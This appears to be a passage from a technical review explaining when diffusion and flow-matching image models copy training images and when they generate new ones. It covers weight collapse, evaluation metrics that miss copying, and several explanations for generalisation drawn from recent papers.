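Unlike the idealised examples so far, photographs do not vary independently in every coordinate. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so most of the 3,072 numbers in a small picture can be approximately predicted from the rest. The effective dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data really vary.

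The same derivation applies when the spread differs between directions. If the data have spread σ_k in direction k, balance occurs at the bandwidth h where the product of (1 + σ_k^2/h^2) over all directions equals N^2. A direction with no variation contributes a factor of 1 and so has no effect, and one whose spread is small compared with h has almost none. With 50,000 examples and a spread of 1 in 16 directions, collapse occurs at t = 0.63. Adding 3,056 directions with a spread of 0.01 moves the collapse time only to 0.62, whereas it would be 0.08 if all 3,072 directions had a spread of 1.

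Achilli and colleagues derived the collapse threshold for data confined to D directions within a much larger space. The threshold depends on N^(2/D), with D replacing the number of pixels in the exponent. Avoiding collapse then takes a number of examples exponential in D, so a modest set can be enough if D is small. They also curved the flat D-dimensional surface by passing every coordinate through an S-shaped function, and solved the resulting equations numerically. The collapse time followed much the same trend.

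Higher resolution still moves collapse to an earlier flow time. Suppose each pixel in the stored pictures becomes a block of four identical pixels. The pictures vary in the same number of directions, but the spread along each direction doubles because four pixels now change together. Collapse then happens at twice the bandwidth, which moves it from t = 0.63 to t = 0.46 in the example with 16 directions. The same detail is visible at that moment, since averaging over each block of four pixels halves the noise. The number of examples needed to reach a given level of detail therefore stays the same.

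CIFAR-10 provides a rough check. Its pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5 when scaled to run from -1 to 1. If all 3,072 values were independent, the collapse would occur at t = 0.14. Correlations between pixels should delay it, because for a given total variance, collapse is earliest when the values vary equally and independently. Bertrand and colleagues found that the exact velocity on CIFAR-10 already pointed closely towards the path's own example before t = 0.2, so the delay appears to be small for these images.

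One reason the nearest example takes all the weight is that the effective dimension of photographs, though far below the number of pixels, is still fairly high. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) estimates local dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a picture. The estimates for CIFAR and ImageNet were often above 30, but they are only a guide because they apply to features from a recognition network, not to pixels. With 30 directions of equal spread, delaying collapse until h is half that spread would take 5^15 examples, or about 30 billion.

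The effective number of examples can differ greatly between datasets with the same number of coordinates. In 16 dimensions, Smola measured about 1 for Gaussian mixtures and 13.4 for ImageNet features, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Rescaling the features to vary equally in all directions reduced their effective number to 1.1.

Unequal spreads also mean that variety can be lost gradually. Stored examples lie farthest apart along the directions in which they vary most, so a shrinking bandwidth separates them there first, while neighbouring examples still blur together along directions of small variation. In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) saw signs of this gradual loss in networks they trained on different-sized subsets of five image collections, including CIFAR-10, celebrity portraits and photographs of churches. This led them to a theory,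 based on the random energy model, in which the directions of greatest variation are lost first.

For each network, they estimated the number of directions in which its output could vary at a fixed, very low noise level. The number was stable with around 10,000 training images, declined smoothly between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero for smaller sets, as expected if every output were a copy. In the middle of this range, images from the CIFAR-10 and church networks looked foggy and washed out, while those from the portrait network did not. A single threshold would have produced a sudden drop. But these were trained networks, not the exact solution, so the smooth decline may partly reflect how the networks learn.

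### Low-contrast images and hubs

In high-dimensional data, a few points are often the nearest neighbours of many others. Radovanović and colleagues studied this effect, called hubness, in 2010, and *Exploring and Exploiting Hubness Priors for High-Quality GAN Latent Sampling* (2022) describes it as an inherent property of such data. *GICDM* (2026) gives an example from LSUN photographs of bedrooms, compared by features from a recognition network. One photograph was among the five nearest neighbours of 62 others, although the average across the set must be five. Many of those 62 had little in common with it in content. After a correction for hubness, only 5 of them still had it among their five nearest neighbours.

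Hubness, the tendency of a few points to be the nearest neighbour of many others, is far stronger when one of the two things compared is noise. In *Distance Marching for Generative Modeling*, Wang, Mehta and colleagues (2026) looked up the nearest of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for a large number of noisy points. When the points were nearly pure noise, only 0.17% of the images, about 85, were ever the nearest. Eight images accounted for 92.8% of the matches, and one of them, a pale, low-contrast picture, accounted for 62.2%.

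The algebra of distance explains why the pale pictures come out nearest. For a noise point x and an image s,

||x - s||^2 = ||x||^2 - 2 x · s + ||s||^2

If pixel values are scaled so that mid-grey is 0, an image of ordinary contrast, with values typically 0.5 away from grey, has a squared length ||s||^2 of about 768. For a faint image with values 0.1 away from grey, it is about 31. The middle term is random but typically only about 55 for the ordinary image and 11 for the faint one, so the faint image is closer to almost any noise point, whatever it depicts.

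A training method that matched each noise point with its nearest image would therefore teach the network to produce mostly pale pictures, which is why Wang and colleagues rejected it. Searches for copies can have the same bias if they compare raw pixels. They may return a low-contrast training image as the closest match to an output that looks nothing like it.

The exact empirical field is not biased this way. Its kernel compares the noisy image with t s_i, the stored example scaled by the flow time, rather than with s_i itself. At t = 0.01 the difference of 737 between the two squared lengths shrinks to 0.07, so the faint and the ordinary image have almost equal weights near pure noise. Over the whole flow, each of the N stored examples is the end point of 1/N of the paths, whatever its contrast.

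## Collapsed weights, poor estimates and copying are different things

The third step of the argument is that collapsed weights along the path lead to a copy in the finished image. Statisticians usually measure estimation error instead, which is how far the distribution of outputs is from the population the examples came from. Collapse, copying and poor estimation often occur together, but simple cases and some of Smola's experiments show that they can occur separately.

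### One reference, a thousand near-duplicates and a row of exposures

When a user supplies a single reference image, the exact empirical field copies it in any dimension, and the weights stay constant throughout.

Now suppose that the set holds 1,000 re-saved versions of one small picture with 3,072 pixel values. The versions differ by about 0.01 per value on a scale from -1 to 1, or roughly one brightness level. At t = 0 the effective number is 1,000, and the weighted average already looks like the picture because averaging near-identical images barely changes them. Halfway through the flow, the effective number is still above 700. By the threshold formula, one version dominates the weights at about t = 0.87, when the choice of version no longer makes a visible difference. The effective number would therefore indicate averaging over many images for most of the flow, even though the output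 is a copy.

Duplicates strongly affect trained networks too. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 after repeating 64 of its images between 2 and 800 times. Of the 50,000 images the model generated, 16,605 were copies of those 64.

Researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) counts the directions in which outputs can vary near a given picture. A lower count in the model than in the true distribution indicates overfitting, while a low count in both means the data vary little there. The framework treats duplicates as a feature of the data. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) rejects this view, arguing that repeats come from biased sampling.

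Late collapse does not prevent copying either. For example, a dataset might hold 50 exposures of one scene, each brighter than the last by 0.01 in every pixel value. The pictures have 3,072 coordinates but lie on a single line, so only the noise along that line affects their relative weights. Neighbouring exposures are about 0.55 apart, and the nearest one usually has more than 98% of the weight once the bandwidth falls to a quarter of that gap, at t = 0.88. If the pixel values varied by the same amount but independently of one another, collapse would come at about t = 0.26. Before t = 0.88, the average can fall between two exposures, which gives a new and plausible picture. But following the exact field to t = 1 still leads to a stored exposure.

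Data of this kind are also easier to estimate. *On the minimax optimality of Flow Matching* (Kunkel and Trabs, 2025) showed that when data lie in a flat subspace, how fast flow matching approaches the true distribution depends on the dimension of the subspace, not of the space around it.

Whether copies make a poor estimate depends on the measure. Under total variation distance, exact copies are the worst possible estimate of a continuous distribution. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the outputs would have to move, on average, to match the true distribution. Ruthotto and Treister point out that if the exact flow stops at a positive noise level, its Wasserstein error shrinks at nearly the best rate any method can achieve, even though every output is still a stored example plus noise.

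### Smola's tests on shells and whitened features

Smola compared the exact empirical field with a trained transformer on data in 16 dimensions. The score was the square of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) analysed in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. It uses a similarity function k(a, b), here a Gaussian that equals 1 when a and b coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

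MMD^2 = average k(x, x') + average k(y, y') - 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x' are independent draws from the true distribution, and y and y' are independent outputs of the generator. If the two distributions are identical, the three averages are equal and the result is 0. If the outputs bunch together or lie in the wrong place, the result is positive.

One test used spherical shells, which Smola describes as distributions around a centre that vary only in the radial direction. The effective number of references was 7.1, so several still contributed to the average, yet the exact field's MMD^2 was 10.9 times the transformer's. Smola attributes this to geometry mismatch, since the kernel smooths equally in every direction. However, a single effective number describes only one moment. On shells in 8 dimensions, it fell from about 44 at t = 0.1 to about 1 at t = 0.9.

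The other test used ImageNet photographs described by DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which are similar for pictures with similar content. Smola kept the 16 combinations of features that varied most, then caused collapse by whitening them, which means rescaling them to vary equally in every direction.

| Data in 16 dimensions | Effective number | Exact field's MMD^2 divided by the transformer's |
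|---|---|---|
| Shells | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet features | 13.4 | 0.99 |
| Whitened ImageNet features | 1.1 | 0.74 |

A ratio below 1 means that the exact field did better. The exact field's MMD^2 stayed between 0.0075 and 0.0077 across five strengths of whitening, so the ratio's fall from 0.99 to 0.74 probably reflects a worse transformer. Smola concludes that collapse alone does not spoil the exact field's output, because the nearest neighbours in these features belong to the same class with or without whitening.

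Smola's definitions suggest a simpler explanation, which the paper does not give. The exact field returns the references with a little noise (standard deviation 0.01 here), whether the weights collapse early or late. The timing of collapse can therefore affect the final score only through errors from taking finite steps. Those errors seem to be small, since a more accurate solver improved MMD^2 by only 2.4% in a two-dimensional test. The exact field also returned its references on the shells, so the ratio of 10.9 compares the transformer with a generator that copies and cannot isolate the effect of the kernel's shape.

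### A generator that only copies can score well

One can work out the score of a pure copier from the definition of MMD. Suppose a generator returns one of m references at random, and the references are independent draws from the true distribution. Averaged over possible reference sets, its squared discrepancy is

MMD^2 = (1 - κ) / m

where κ is the average similarity of two independent draws from the true distribution. The number of dimensions does not appear. With 50 references the score is at most 0.02, and it approaches zero as the set grows, although every output is a copy. The exact field's scores of about 0.0075 on ImageNet features are what one would expect from a copier with a few dozen references.

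A low MMD is therefore not evidence that a generator avoids copying. This is an inference from the definitions, not a result Smola reports, but it limits what the experiments can show. On ImageNet features the transformer and the exact field scored about the same, which could happen whether the transformer copied its references or produced new points. The results on the shells are more informative. If a share p of the outputs were random copies and the rest were perfect new samples, MMD^2 would be p^2 times the pure copier's score. A score 10.9 times lower rules out that every output is a copy, but on this simple model up to 30% of them still could be. Smola did not measure how close individual outputs came to the references, which would have shown whether they were copies.

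### Too few references

To isolate the third failure, support scarcity, Smola used the unwhitened ImageNet features, on which the exact field was competitive, and trained separate transformers for sets of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 references. The transformer's MMD^2 was 24% lower than the exact field's with 10 references, but this advantage ended near 25 references.

By the formula for a pure copier, the exact field would need about 13 references instead of 10 to achieve a 24% reduction. The transformer makes up for the missing references with what it has learned from other tasks. The exact field is the best predictor only if the references are the whole population. A model trained on many reference sets can average over the distributions that a given set might plausibly have come from, and this averaging matters most when the set is small.

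The benefit depends on the new task resembling the training tasks. Smola tested this in two dimensions with four families of distributions: clusters, rings, crescents and spirals. A transformer trained on the first three had 2.3 times less error than the exact field on spirals, but one trained on the three curved families had 37 times more error on clusters. By this measure, returning the references unchanged would have been far better than using the second transformer. Smola hypothesises that learning transfers between families with similar underlying shapes.

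### The error bound does not cover the collapsed state

Smola also gives a theoretical reason to expect collapse to damage the estimate. It is a bound on the squared difference between the exact empirical velocity and the velocity for the true distribution. Leaving aside constants and the small final noise, the bound is

t^d / (m (1 - t)^(d+2) f)

where m is the number of references, d the dimension and f the density of the data at the rescaled point. After t = 0.5 it grows exponentially with dimension.

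The derivation requires m × h^d to grow without limit, so that many references lie within one bandwidth of the point. Collapse is the opposite condition, in which few references lie that close. With 50 references at t = 0.56, m × h^d is about 31 in two dimensions but only about 1 in sixteen dimensions, and it shrinks further as the flow continues.

The error also cannot keep growing exponentially once the weights have collapsed. The weighted average always lies among the references, so if each coordinate has a spread of about 1, its squared distance from the correct answer grows only roughly in proportion to d. Both objections are inferences from the paper's stated assumptions. Neither undermines Smola's measurements on Gaussian mixtures, or the bound as an account of how the average becomes unstable while many references still contribute. But the evidence for the claim about high dimensions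 must come from the measurements rather than the bound.

### Why FID, precision and recall miss copies

Common scores for image generators have the same weakness as MMD. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, passes real and generated images through a recognition network and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each set:

FID = ||μ_1 - μ_2||^2 + trace(Σ_1 + Σ_2 - 2(Σ_1 Σ_2)^(1/2))

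Copies drawn evenly from a training set have nearly the same mean and covariance as the set itself, so their FID against it is close to zero. Precision is roughly the share of generated images close to real ones, and recall is roughly the share of real images close to generated ones. A generator that copies the whole training set scores almost perfectly on both.

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) shows that scores used to evaluate generative models can miss copying. The paper tests kernel density estimates, which have the same form as the exact field's output when some noise remains. The estimates were fitted to 2,000 points forming two crescents, with bandwidths from 0.001, which gives near-perfect copies, to 10, which blurs the crescents away. Fréchet distance, precision and recall were each practically the same at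 every bandwidth below the best one. A version of MMD that also used held-out data failed to detect the copying too. Meehan and colleagues explain that such scores detect over-representation, meaning too many outputs in one region, so they can react when a generator copies a few training points too often, but not when it copies evenly.

Scoring outputs against held-out images does not solve the problem. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 until they went from generating new images to copying training images. Throughout training, FID was almost the same against the training images as against test images. Both sets are samples from the same population, so their overall statistics are similar, and outputs with statistics close to those of one set are also close to those of the other.

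*On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) analyses a competition whose organisers removed entries that had memorised the training set, mostly on purpose. Memorisation is a well-known way to get a good FID. On both leaderboards, the correlation between FID and distance to the training images was above 0.95. Some correlation is expected, because good images of any kind lie nearer to real ones, but ranking by FID gives no protection against copying.

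### Measurements that reveal copying

Detecting copies requires comparing individual outputs with individual stored examples. Meehan and colleagues use held-out data to decide how close is too close. They measure the distance from each generated sample to its nearest training example, and do the same for real samples the model never saw. If the generator is sound, a generated sample should be closer than a held-out one about half the time. If it is closer much more often, the generator is copying. They run the comparison separately in different regions of the data, because poor outputs in one region can otherwise offset copying in another.

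Smola's synthetic tasks would suit this test because new samples are easy to generate. For 50 references from a standard Gaussian in 16 dimensions, an output of the exact field lies about 0.04 from the nearest reference, while a new sample is typically about 3.5 away.

The test is less dependable on photographs. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) applied it and two other automated measures to CIFAR-10 generators whose copies they had already found by direct search, and none of the three was reliable. Meehan's statistic gave much the same results when they replaced the training set with test images, which the generators could not have memorised, so it mainly reflected something other than copying. They recommend searching for copies directly, with a pixel distance calibrated against other nearby training images, although this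 takes a lot of labour and tuning.

The common one-third rule also makes a direct comparison. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) applies it to portraits and treats FID as secondary. But the rule fails on the thousand near-duplicates. If an output is one of the versions plus noise of 0.01 per pixel value, its distance to that version is about 0.6 times its distance to the next nearest. The rule counts an output as a copy only if this ratio is below a third, so it would count an obvious copy as new. A fixed similarity threshold avoids this problem. Marion and Wu, for instance, count an output as a copy if a network trained to recognise copied pictures rates its similarity to a training image above 0.6.

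Searching a generator's outputs can find only the copies it produces. López Amado and colleagues added a few unusual pictures to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, repeating each between 1 and 32 times, and drew 100,000 samples from each trained model. Pictures repeated fewer than about eight times never appeared. The researchers then started from each added picture and ran the network repeatedly on its own output at a fixed noise-level setting, to find the highest setting at which it still returned the picture. Of the added coloured handwritten digits that had never appeared in a sample, 88.2% were still returned at higher settings than almost all similar digits left out of training, so the network had retained traces of them.

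## Why trained networks usually generate new images

The exact solution to the training problem returns only stored examples, so a network that generates new images has not reached that solution. The fourth step of the argument for copying is that trained networks behave like the exact solution. Whether this holds depends on how far the networks deviate from that solution and where they do so.

Bertrand and colleagues measured the failure by training the same network on CIFAR-10 subsets of 10 to 10,000 images. They used a U-Net with 34 million parameters, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions. With 10 images, its velocity stayed close to the exact one. The difference grew with the size of the set, mainly around t = 0.15 and near t = 1. With 1,000 images, the velocity was already less accurate, but the outputs were still near-copies. They clearly differed from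 the training images only when the set had more than about 3,000 images.

One experiment tested which of the two periods matters by using a hybrid sampler that follows the exact field up to a chosen time and the trained network from then on. When the switch came at t = 0.2 or earlier, the outputs were as far from the training images as the network's own outputs. When it came at t = 0.4 or later, the outputs were almost the same training images that the exact field produces alone. The novelty therefore arises early, and the errors near t = 1 do not cause it. The experiment also shows that a network that normally generates new images will complete a training image if something else has brought the sample close enough to it.

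### Noise in the training targets

The network's training target, x_1 - x_0 for one random pair of image and noise, equals the exact velocity only on average. Vastola proposed in 2025 that this randomness keeps networks from learning the exact solution. This is plausible for two-dimensional data, where the paths of many pairs pass through the same point for much of the flow.

For images, the randomness disappears early, because the random target and the exact velocity are practically the same once the kernel weights collapse. On CIFAR-10 this happens before t = 0.2. Bertrand and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger photographs at several resolutions and found that the change was sharper at higher resolutions.

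They then removed most of the remaining randomness in the targets by computing each one as a kernel-weighted average over 128, 256 or 1,000 training images, instead of from a single pair. The average always included the image that had been mixed with noise. This does not change the solution of the training problem. On CIFAR-10 and on celebrity portraits, image quality did not suffer, and it improved slightly as the average included more images.

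This second experiment is weaker evidence than the first. It measured FID, which does not detect copying, and it averaged over 1,000 images, which does not give the exact target for a set of 50,000. When a noisy image's own example has as much weight as all the others in the full set together, the 999 others in the average have only a fiftieth of that weight. The image's own example then gets 98% of the total, and the target is almost as random as it was without averaging. By the threshold formula for independent pixel values, this problem affects only the period from about t = 0.12 to t = 0.14, but that is close to the time when the learned velocity differs most from the exact one. The main evidence against Vastola's proposal is that targets are noisy for only a small part of the flow.

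### Good images appear early in training and copies appear late

A network approaches the exact solution gradually, and developers may stop training before it gets there. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, tested this on greyscale celebrity portraits of 32 by 32 pixels. They trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 portraits. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted copies by the one-third rule.

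Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the training set. Copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 portraits and 10 million for 32,768. Between these two times, the network generates good images that are not copies. By these figures, the interval exists only for sets of more than about 330 portraits, and it lengthens as the set grows.

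Networks with larger training sets begin to copy later, even when all the networks have processed each of their images equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this with a control in which every step used the whole training set, and the delay was still proportional to the size of the set. They ran the control because, with 512 images in each step, 300 steps per image means that the network has processed every portrait about 150,000 times, regardless of the size of the set. The number of repetitions alone could therefore have explained when copying began.

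Their explanation is based on the shape of the exact field, whose direction changes abruptly at low noise between the region that leads to one stored image and the region that leads to the next. Neural networks learn smooth functions before abrupt ones, a tendency called spectral bias. The abrupt part of the field is specific to the training set, but the smooth part depends little on which images are in the set, so a network that has learned only the smooth part generalises.

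They derived the same two timescales for a simplified two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer and Gaussian data. Training such a network reduces the error separately along many directions in parameter space. Along each direction, the error shrinks like exp(-λτ), where τ is training time and λ is that direction's eigenvalue. When the network has many more parameters than training examples, the relevant eigenvalues fall into two groups. The large ones do not depend on the number of examples, and the network learns their directions quickly and generalises. The small ones belong to the memorising directions, which take time proportional to the number of examples to learn.

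The portrait experiments used small networks and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which each update carries over part of the previous ones. Most developers use the Adam optimiser instead. Marion and Wu used Adam on colour images from CIFAR-10, with sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images and networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. They counted memorisation as starting when the error on held-out images began to diverge from the error on training images. Memorisation again started later in proportion to the size of the set, and sooner in proportion to the number of images in each step. Favero and colleagues had independently found the same dependence on set size in 2025.

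The size of the training steps may matter as well as their number. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that gradient descent with a large learning rate cannot settle in a narrow minimum, such as the copying solution, because each step overshoots it. In Marion and Wu's runs, a higher learning rate delayed memorisation relative to the amount of training and gave better images before memorisation began. But these benefits appeared during training, and the argument about narrow minima applies only to where training ends.

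### Too many images for the network to store

An older explanation is limited network capacity. The exact field becomes more complicated with every stored image, so a network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent it for a large set. Gu and colleagues also found that networks go from copying to generating new images as the training set grows, which fits this explanation. But an experiment with limited training time cannot show whether a network is unable to copy or has not copied yet.

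Bonnaire and colleagues separated the two possibilities by finding the smallest training set that produced no copies, first when image quality levelled off, and then after three and eight times as much training. The required set grew each time. They expect it to stop growing at a limit that depends on the network's size, and expect that a network trained on more images than this would never copy, however long it trained. In their simplified network, the limit equals the number of parameters. Nobody has located the limit for real U-Nets, although the network trained on 32,768 portraits still had nearly the same error on training and held-out images after 11 million steps.

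The ratio of parameters to images also does not predict image quality. In Marion and Wu's runs, larger networks began to memorise sooner but generated better images before that point. Larger training sets delayed memorisation and also gave better images. Adding parameters therefore affected quality differently from removing images, although both raise the ratio. Within the limit set by capacity, training time determines whether a network copies.

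### Matching patches instead of whole images

Limits on training time and capacity explain why a network does not copy its training images, but a network that misses the exact solution could still produce nonsense. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out what a convolutional network would generate if it solved the training problem as well as its design permits.

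A convolutional network calculates each output pixel from a limited window of input pixels around it, a restriction called locality. It also applies the same calculation at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. This property is called equivariance. Suppose that the network must predict the finished value of one pixel and has only the noisy patch x_P around it. Bayes' rule works as before, but with patches in place of images. Let q_1, q_2, ... be all the patches of that size, from every position in every training image. Each has the weight

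w_j = exp(-||x_P - t q_j||^2 / (2(1 - t)^2)) / sum over k of exp(-||x_P - t q_k||^2 / (2(1 - t)^2))

and the best prediction for the pixel is the average of the central pixels of all these patches, with these weights. This is the exact solution again, applied separately around every pixel.

Equivariance alone would produce only training images shifted horizontally or vertically. Locality alone lets different parts of a picture come from different training images, but each part must stay in its original position. With both restrictions, any part of any training image can appear anywhere. Real networks usually pad the edges of an image with zeros, which reveals where the edges are, so patches near an edge match only training patches at the same distance from an edge.

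Nearest-neighbour collapse still happens under these rules, but patch by patch. The weights around each pixel concentrate on one training patch, and distant pixels can use patches from different photographs. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if a path converges, every pixel in the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch nearest to its surroundings. The result is a mosaic that is consistent with the training set in every small window but does not copy any training image as a whole.

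In the simplest example, the training set has two images, one all black and one all white. The exact empirical field can generate only those two. A field restricted to windows of 3 by 3 pixels can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

Patches also collapse later than whole images, because they have fewer dimensions. A colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 27 values, and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images contain about 51 million such patches. If pixel values varied independently, the threshold formula would give a collapse time of about t = 0.77 for these patches, compared with t = 0.14 for whole images.

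To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. They first measured how wide a window each network effectively used. It was wide near pure noise and shrank to 3 by 3 pixels at the end, so they made the formula's window shrink to match. The table gives the median r^2 over 100 pictures, where 1 is a perfect match. The ResNet is a simpler convolutional network whose window cannot exceed 17 by 17 pixels. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

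| Data and network | Patch formula | Exact solution for whole images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST, U-Net | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Celebrity portraits, U-Net | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

For the portraits, the formula worked best without equivariance, meaning that patches stayed in their original positions. Eyes and mouths are in similar places in all the portraits, so position is informative.

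The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the flow, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture becomes a leg or a gap regardless of how many legs the rest of the picture has.

The match between individual pictures is strong evidence that these networks combine patches, but it is less clear why they do so. Kamb and Ganguli could not predict the window sizes and had to measure them from each trained network. The ResNet's window is limited by design, but a U-Net's can cover an entire 32 by 32 picture, so a limited window does not prevent it from copying. Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Nets did copy when trained long enough on few images. Something else must lead a U-Net to use small windows, and Kamb and Ganguli suggest that it may use the widest window it can handle with a reasonable number of parameters.

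Attention also breaks the theory's assumption of locality, because it links distant parts of an image. The formula still accounted for much of the output of the one tested network with attention. That network often seemed to turn the formula's mosaic into a coherent object. Many large generators are transformers, which consist mainly of attention layers, and the theory does not yet cover them.

### Points that training almost never reaches

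Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, offer an explanation that does not depend on the network's design. They point out that the training error measures a network's accuracy only at noisy versions of training images, which occupy a tiny part of the space. In d dimensions, almost all noisy versions of a stored image s lie in a thin shell around t s, at a distance of about (1 - t) sqrt(d). For a CIFAR-10 image at t = 0.5, this distance is 27.7 and typically varies by only about 0.35. The shells around different images hardly overlap for most of the flow, and inside each one the correct velocity points to the shell's stored image.

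Song and colleagues tracked the sampling paths of SiT-XL, a large transformer trained on ImageNet, as it generated images. The paths left the shells after a few steps and did not return, so the network had to compute the remaining velocities at points where it had received practically no training. When the researchers instead started from a noisy training image inside a shell, at any flow time after about 0.2, the same network reliably restored that image.

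Song and colleagues compared four sizes of the SiT network. The larger ones were closer to the exact field inside the shells and farther from it outside, a pattern they call selective underfitting. This changes the meaning of step four of the argument. A network can behave like the exact solution wherever its training error is measured and still generate new images, because its samples pass through other regions during generation.

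This also explains a puzzle about classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between a network's predictions with and without a label. Inside a shell, the exact velocities with and without the label point to the same training image, so there is almost nothing to amplify. But the network's two predictions differ clearly during generation, which is possible if the samples are outside the shells.

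In their main experiment, Song and colleagues trained networks to match the exact velocity field of a small set of ImageNet pictures. Networks trained only on noisy versions of those pictures, as in ordinary training, generated new images. Other networks were trained on noisy versions of many more pictures, with the velocities still calculated from the small set. These networks reproduced pictures from the small set, whatever their architecture. Both groups were trained on the same field, but the second group was trained on it over a larger region.

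The result shows that untrained regions make new images possible. However, the additional training also directly taught the networks to turn unfamiliar pictures into stored ones, so their copying is not surprising. The experiment also does not explain why a network's predictions outside the shells look like photographs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism remains unclear. Architecture is a natural candidate. In their comparison, networks with more convolution generated better images for a given training error, although transformers reached a low training error with less computation.

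Ruthotto and Treister mention that researchers have also attributed new images to the finite number of sampling steps. This cannot be a sufficient explanation, because Kamb and Ganguli's baseline, the exact solution run with only 20 steps, still produced training images. Coarse steps could contribute indirectly by moving a sample off the exact path to a point where the network has to extrapolate.

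### Networks overfit most at intermediate noise

The distinction between copying and generating new images does not show the large differences between noise levels. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with one of the same design trained on 1,000. By the one-third rule, 92.2% of the outputs from the network trained on 1,000 images were copies, while the network trained on the full set produced none.

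They then tested single predictions by adding noise to a picture that neither network had trained on, asking for the finished image in one step, and checking whether the result was a near-copy of a training image. The exact solution for the 1,000 images gave a near-copy almost every time after t = 0.77. The network trained on those images did so in at most about 26% of cases, between t = 0.16 and t = 0.48, and almost never near the end of the flow. So a network can produce copies in nine out of ten finished images even though it differs greatly from the exact solution at most noise levels.

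Next, they exchanged the two networks for part of the flow and generated 256 images each time.

| Part of the flow exchanged | Copies from the 1,000-image network | Copies from the 50,000-image network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| Before t = 0.11 | 93.0% | 0% |
| t = 0.11 to 0.88 | 0% | 92.2% |
| After t = 0.88 | 91.0% | 0% |

The middle period determines the outcome. It includes the interval from t = 0.2 to t = 0.4, when Bertrand and colleagues' hybrid samples became tied to a training image.

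Dodson and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions for copying, which are both met only in the middle of the flow. One training image must have nearly all the kernel weight, and the shells around the training images must be large enough to include noisy versions of other pictures. Near pure noise, the weights are still spread out, and every network predicts much the same blur. Near the end of the flow, one image has nearly all the weight, but the shells are so small that an unfamiliar picture falls outside them, so the network has learned nothing that would pull the picture towards a training image.

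Networks that generate new images also overfit in this middle range. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured the gap between a network's error in restoring held-out images and its error in restoring training images, as a fraction of the training error. In widely used diffusion models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gap was largest at intermediate noise. It grew with training time and model size, and shrank with larger training sets. After enough training, the error on held-out images began to rise while the error on training images kept falling.

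They reproduced this pattern with a formula for an imperfect network. Let z be the noisy image, rescaled as before, h the bandwidth, and δ the size of the network's error. The imperfect prediction is

(δ^2 z + h^2 m) / (h^2 + δ^2)

where m is the exact weighted average, calculated at the larger bandwidth sqrt(h^2 + δ^2). When h is much larger than δ and than the distances between images, the prediction is close to the mean of the whole training set, which favours no particular image. When h is much smaller than δ, the prediction is nearly the noisy image itself, so training and held-out images again fare alike. In between, m is close to individual training images and the gap opens. A smaller δ, which corresponds to longer training, makes the gap wider.

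Kaiser and Kollmann also found that, as training went on and models grew, predictions made during generation became more similar to training images than to held-out images of the same class. Their similarity to the held-out images did not fall. A generator can therefore be biased towards its training set even when a search finds no copies, so counting copies gives only a lower limit on what the network has retained about particular images.

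### Can a network fit its training data and still generalise?

In supervised learning, a network learns to give the right label for each example. It can fit every training label, even some wrong ones, and still classify new pictures well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Marion and Wu argue that nothing similar is possible for diffusion models, because memorisation and generalisation are "incompatible" in them. The perfect solution to a diffusion model's training problem determines its output from every starting noise, whereas a classifier that fits its training set perfectly can still give any label to a new picture.

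Song and colleagues, by contrast, compare selective underfitting to benign overfitting. In their account, the network fits the exact field closely inside the shells but can still generalise outside them. This conflicts less with Marion and Wu's position than it seems to, because Marion and Wu describe a network that matches the exact field everywhere, not only in the shells where it is trained. Kaiser and Kollmann's measurements support the view that a network can overfit to some extent and still generate new images.

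Researchers disagree more sharply about whether networks fit the exact field inside the shells. Song and colleagues say that underfitting does not occur there. Bertrand and colleagues measured errors on noisy training images, which lie inside the shells, and found that they grew with the training set. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different times the two groups examined. The early errors in Bertrand and colleagues' measurements peaked around t = 0.15, when the shells are only beginning to separate, while the restored images that Song and colleagues report came from later starting points.

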